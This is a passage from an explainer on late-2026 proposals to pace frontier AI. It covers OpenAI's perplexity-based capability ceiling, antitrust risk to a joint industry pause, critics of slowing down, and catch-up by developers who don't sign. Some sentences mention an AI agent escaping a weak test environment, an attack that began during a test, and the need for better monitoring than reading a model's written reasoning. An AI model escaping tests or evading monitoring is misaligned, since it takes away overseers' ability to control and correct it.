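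Gan's main result follows almost directly from the accord's lack of a speed limit, so it provides little evidence about whether the audits are any good. The model cannot represent the possibility that an auditor finds a weak test environment before an agent escapes from it. The missing speed limit may also explain how the accord got all six signatures. Nvidia and Meta had opposed a common pace earlier that month, and the accord did not commit them to one.

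### OpenAI's ceiling and how to measure it

InfoQ reports that on November 30, hours after Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles for the whole industry. The first would cap how far superintelligent AI may exceed human ability and raise the cap as safety, security and alignment improve. The second would require a developer to show it has adequate safeguards before its models cross each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding even if it were perfectly aligned.

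Developers can't enforce a ceiling on ability until they agree how to measure it. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. At each token, the model assigns a probability, p, to the token that comes next. The logarithm of perplexity is the average of −ln p over the text, so it is zero if the model predicts perfectly and higher if it predicts worse.

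Pachocki published figures that OpenAI has tracked internally. The right-hand column converts them into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave the correct token, assuming he used natural logarithms and averaged over tokens.

| Model | Log perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that OpenAI used in mathematics research | 0.76 | 47% |

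Pachocki reported that the model began solving one open mathematical problem after another at about 0.76. He expects that AI could produce a similar burst of discoveries about pre-training as early as 2027. Under his proposal, developers would agree on a perplexity threshold and promise not to cross it until they reach a safety milestone. One such milestone might be a better way to monitor a model than reading the reasoning it writes down.

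Perplexity measures only part of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks such as hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A developer at the perplexity limit could therefore keep advancing by using its computing power for reinforcement learning. The limit could thus encourage the kind of training that had worried OpenAI most, which the company stopped for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

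Developers could also game the measure by lowering their model's score. This is easier than raising a test score, since almost anyone can make a model predict a particular text worse. Independent evaluators could make such gaming harder by choosing the text in secret and testing the model at several stages of training.

Counting computing power, as Gan's common rule does, would avoid some of these problems. But developers can also advance by using their chips more efficiently, as METR's findings about Anthropic suggest. A workable limit would probably have to combine several measures, and developers would then argue about how to weight them.

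### Why a joint slowdown can look like a cartel

A rule that every developer would welcome may still be illegal if the developers make it themselves. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains the problem under US antitrust law. The Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits against the harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. An agreement between developers to stop building and releasing models is, in form, an agreement to limit output.

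How much legal risk they run depends on the design.

| Design | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure | Little, because nobody has made an agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Intermediate, because one developer's failed test still holds back the others' products |
| Developers formally agree to pause together | High, because a court might condemn the agreement outright |

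Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work also prove that competitors made an agreement. A developer that promises to stop, notifies its rivals, lets them verify that it has stopped and accepts a penalty for cheating gives plaintiffs much of their case.

Safety may not be a defense to an antitrust claim. An association of engineers once banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. But a company would still risk years of litigation and triple damages.

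Six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. On September 12, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals. The plaintiffs call this an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

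They also cite a July statement as an early sign of coordination. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading developers had signed it, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

The executives' statements look like weak evidence of a cartel, because they were public replies to an essay that asked for government help, and none of the executives is known to have promised a particular delay. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A detailed private agreement on the pace of development would be much riskier for the developers, and the lawsuit gives their lawyers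 a reason to advise against one.

Amodei had foreseen the problem. He wanted the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Both may be right, but about different kinds of work. A developer can bring in evaluators or pause its own training without a waiver, but would take a serious legal risk by agreeing with rivals to limit how fast they develop AI.

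Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI developers, whose industry already raises concerns about concentration, but would welcome official guidance on safety cooperation. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into new guidance on how competitors may collaborate. Guidance could explain when a court should weigh a safety pause under the rule of reason, though it would not stop private lawsuits.

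Felstead thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution, because developers that obey a legal duty to stop are not conspiring. When he wrote in June, it was also the least likely solution in the near term. Joint safety standards carry less legal risk than an agreement to stop, since US guidance treats those that qualify under the rule of reason, but Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. The agreements developers can make on their own with the least legal risk therefore do the least to slow the race.

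### The case against a common pace

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), which quotes the Guardian. He argued that developers should hold back products until they know the products are safe, and that new regulations are unnecessary. Following this advice would protect a company's customers from many faults, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began during a test. Nvidia also sells more chips when developers race, as 정 points out.

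Trump called the concern about AI a "hoax" and said a slowdown would only help China. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks competition and liability already give developers enough reason to be careful.

Other critics accept that the race is dangerous but distrust the people proposing to slow it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when led by the company that is winning. The investor Michael Burry called the developers' united front "self-serving" and suspected that their warnings were hype for their share sales and could hide slowing growth.

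Many users were harsher after the November announcements. InfoQ reports that one hoped Google would crush both Anthropic and OpenAI, and that others called the delay safety theater. Another complained that Anthropic had run most of the way to the finish line and now wanted the government to close the track. A few defended the waiting period, including one who compared it to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which make little difference most of the time but matter greatly in an emergency.

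The most useful complaint was that developers would stop releasing models but continue their research internally. Anthropic's 14-day wait and delayed training run both limit internal work, so they partly address this complaint. But users cannot check either one and would have to rely on evaluators the company has given access.

David Sacks, who had already accused large developers of regulatory capture, objected that Anthropic's model bill would cover any AI model trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, about 1 percent of what today's frontier models use. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. According to Sacks, the bill also counts later training toward the total, so a start-up that adapts someone else's open-weight model might need audits and embedded evaluators. Amodei says the rules he supports fall only or disproportionately on frontier companies.

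If Sacks has described the draft correctly, he has a good point about cost, since a fixed expense hurts small companies most. One argument for a low threshold is that training methods improve, so the same amount of computing power produces a more capable model each year. Congress could exempt companies that only make small changes to an existing model and still cover anyone who trains a powerful one from scratch.

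### Developers who don't sign

A slowdown among some developers lasts only until the others catch up. Suppose the signatories are L months ahead, measured at today's full speed. If they slow to a fraction v of that speed and outsiders advance at w, the lead lasts

L / (w − v) months.

If signatories with a six-month lead slow to half speed while outsiders continue at full speed, the outsiders catch up after a year. From then on, the outsiders determine how fast the frontier advances, and the signatories have lost customers and influence. But outsiders may also slow down if they depend on the leaders' work. At three-quarters speed, they would take two years to catch up.

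Chinese developers are only months behind American ones, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. They keep up partly by distilling American models. Just Security adds that American companies are not working together to stop this. Better protection against distillation could therefore give American companies time for a slowdown, and it would also serve their commercial interests.

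Amodei would combine pacing with strict controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, limits on remote access to data centers, and stronger protection against theft. He also wants safety agreements with China, and he praises the White House for setting up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. These aims may conflict, because China has less reason to accept a common pace if the agreement leaves it permanently behind. Without the controls, however, American developers would have a smaller lead and so less time to work on safety before Chinese developers caught up.

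Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares three designs for an enforcement body. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release, as aviation regulators can ground a plane. Hassabis prefers a standards body that the industry pays for and the government oversees. Its reviews would be voluntary but could later become a condition of selling. Altman's proposal, the one aimed most directly at outsiders, is a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. Those that met its standards would get access to frontier models and markets.

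The value of that access depends on what a country can get elsewhere. If it can download an open-weight model that is nearly as good, it gives up little by staying outside the agreement.
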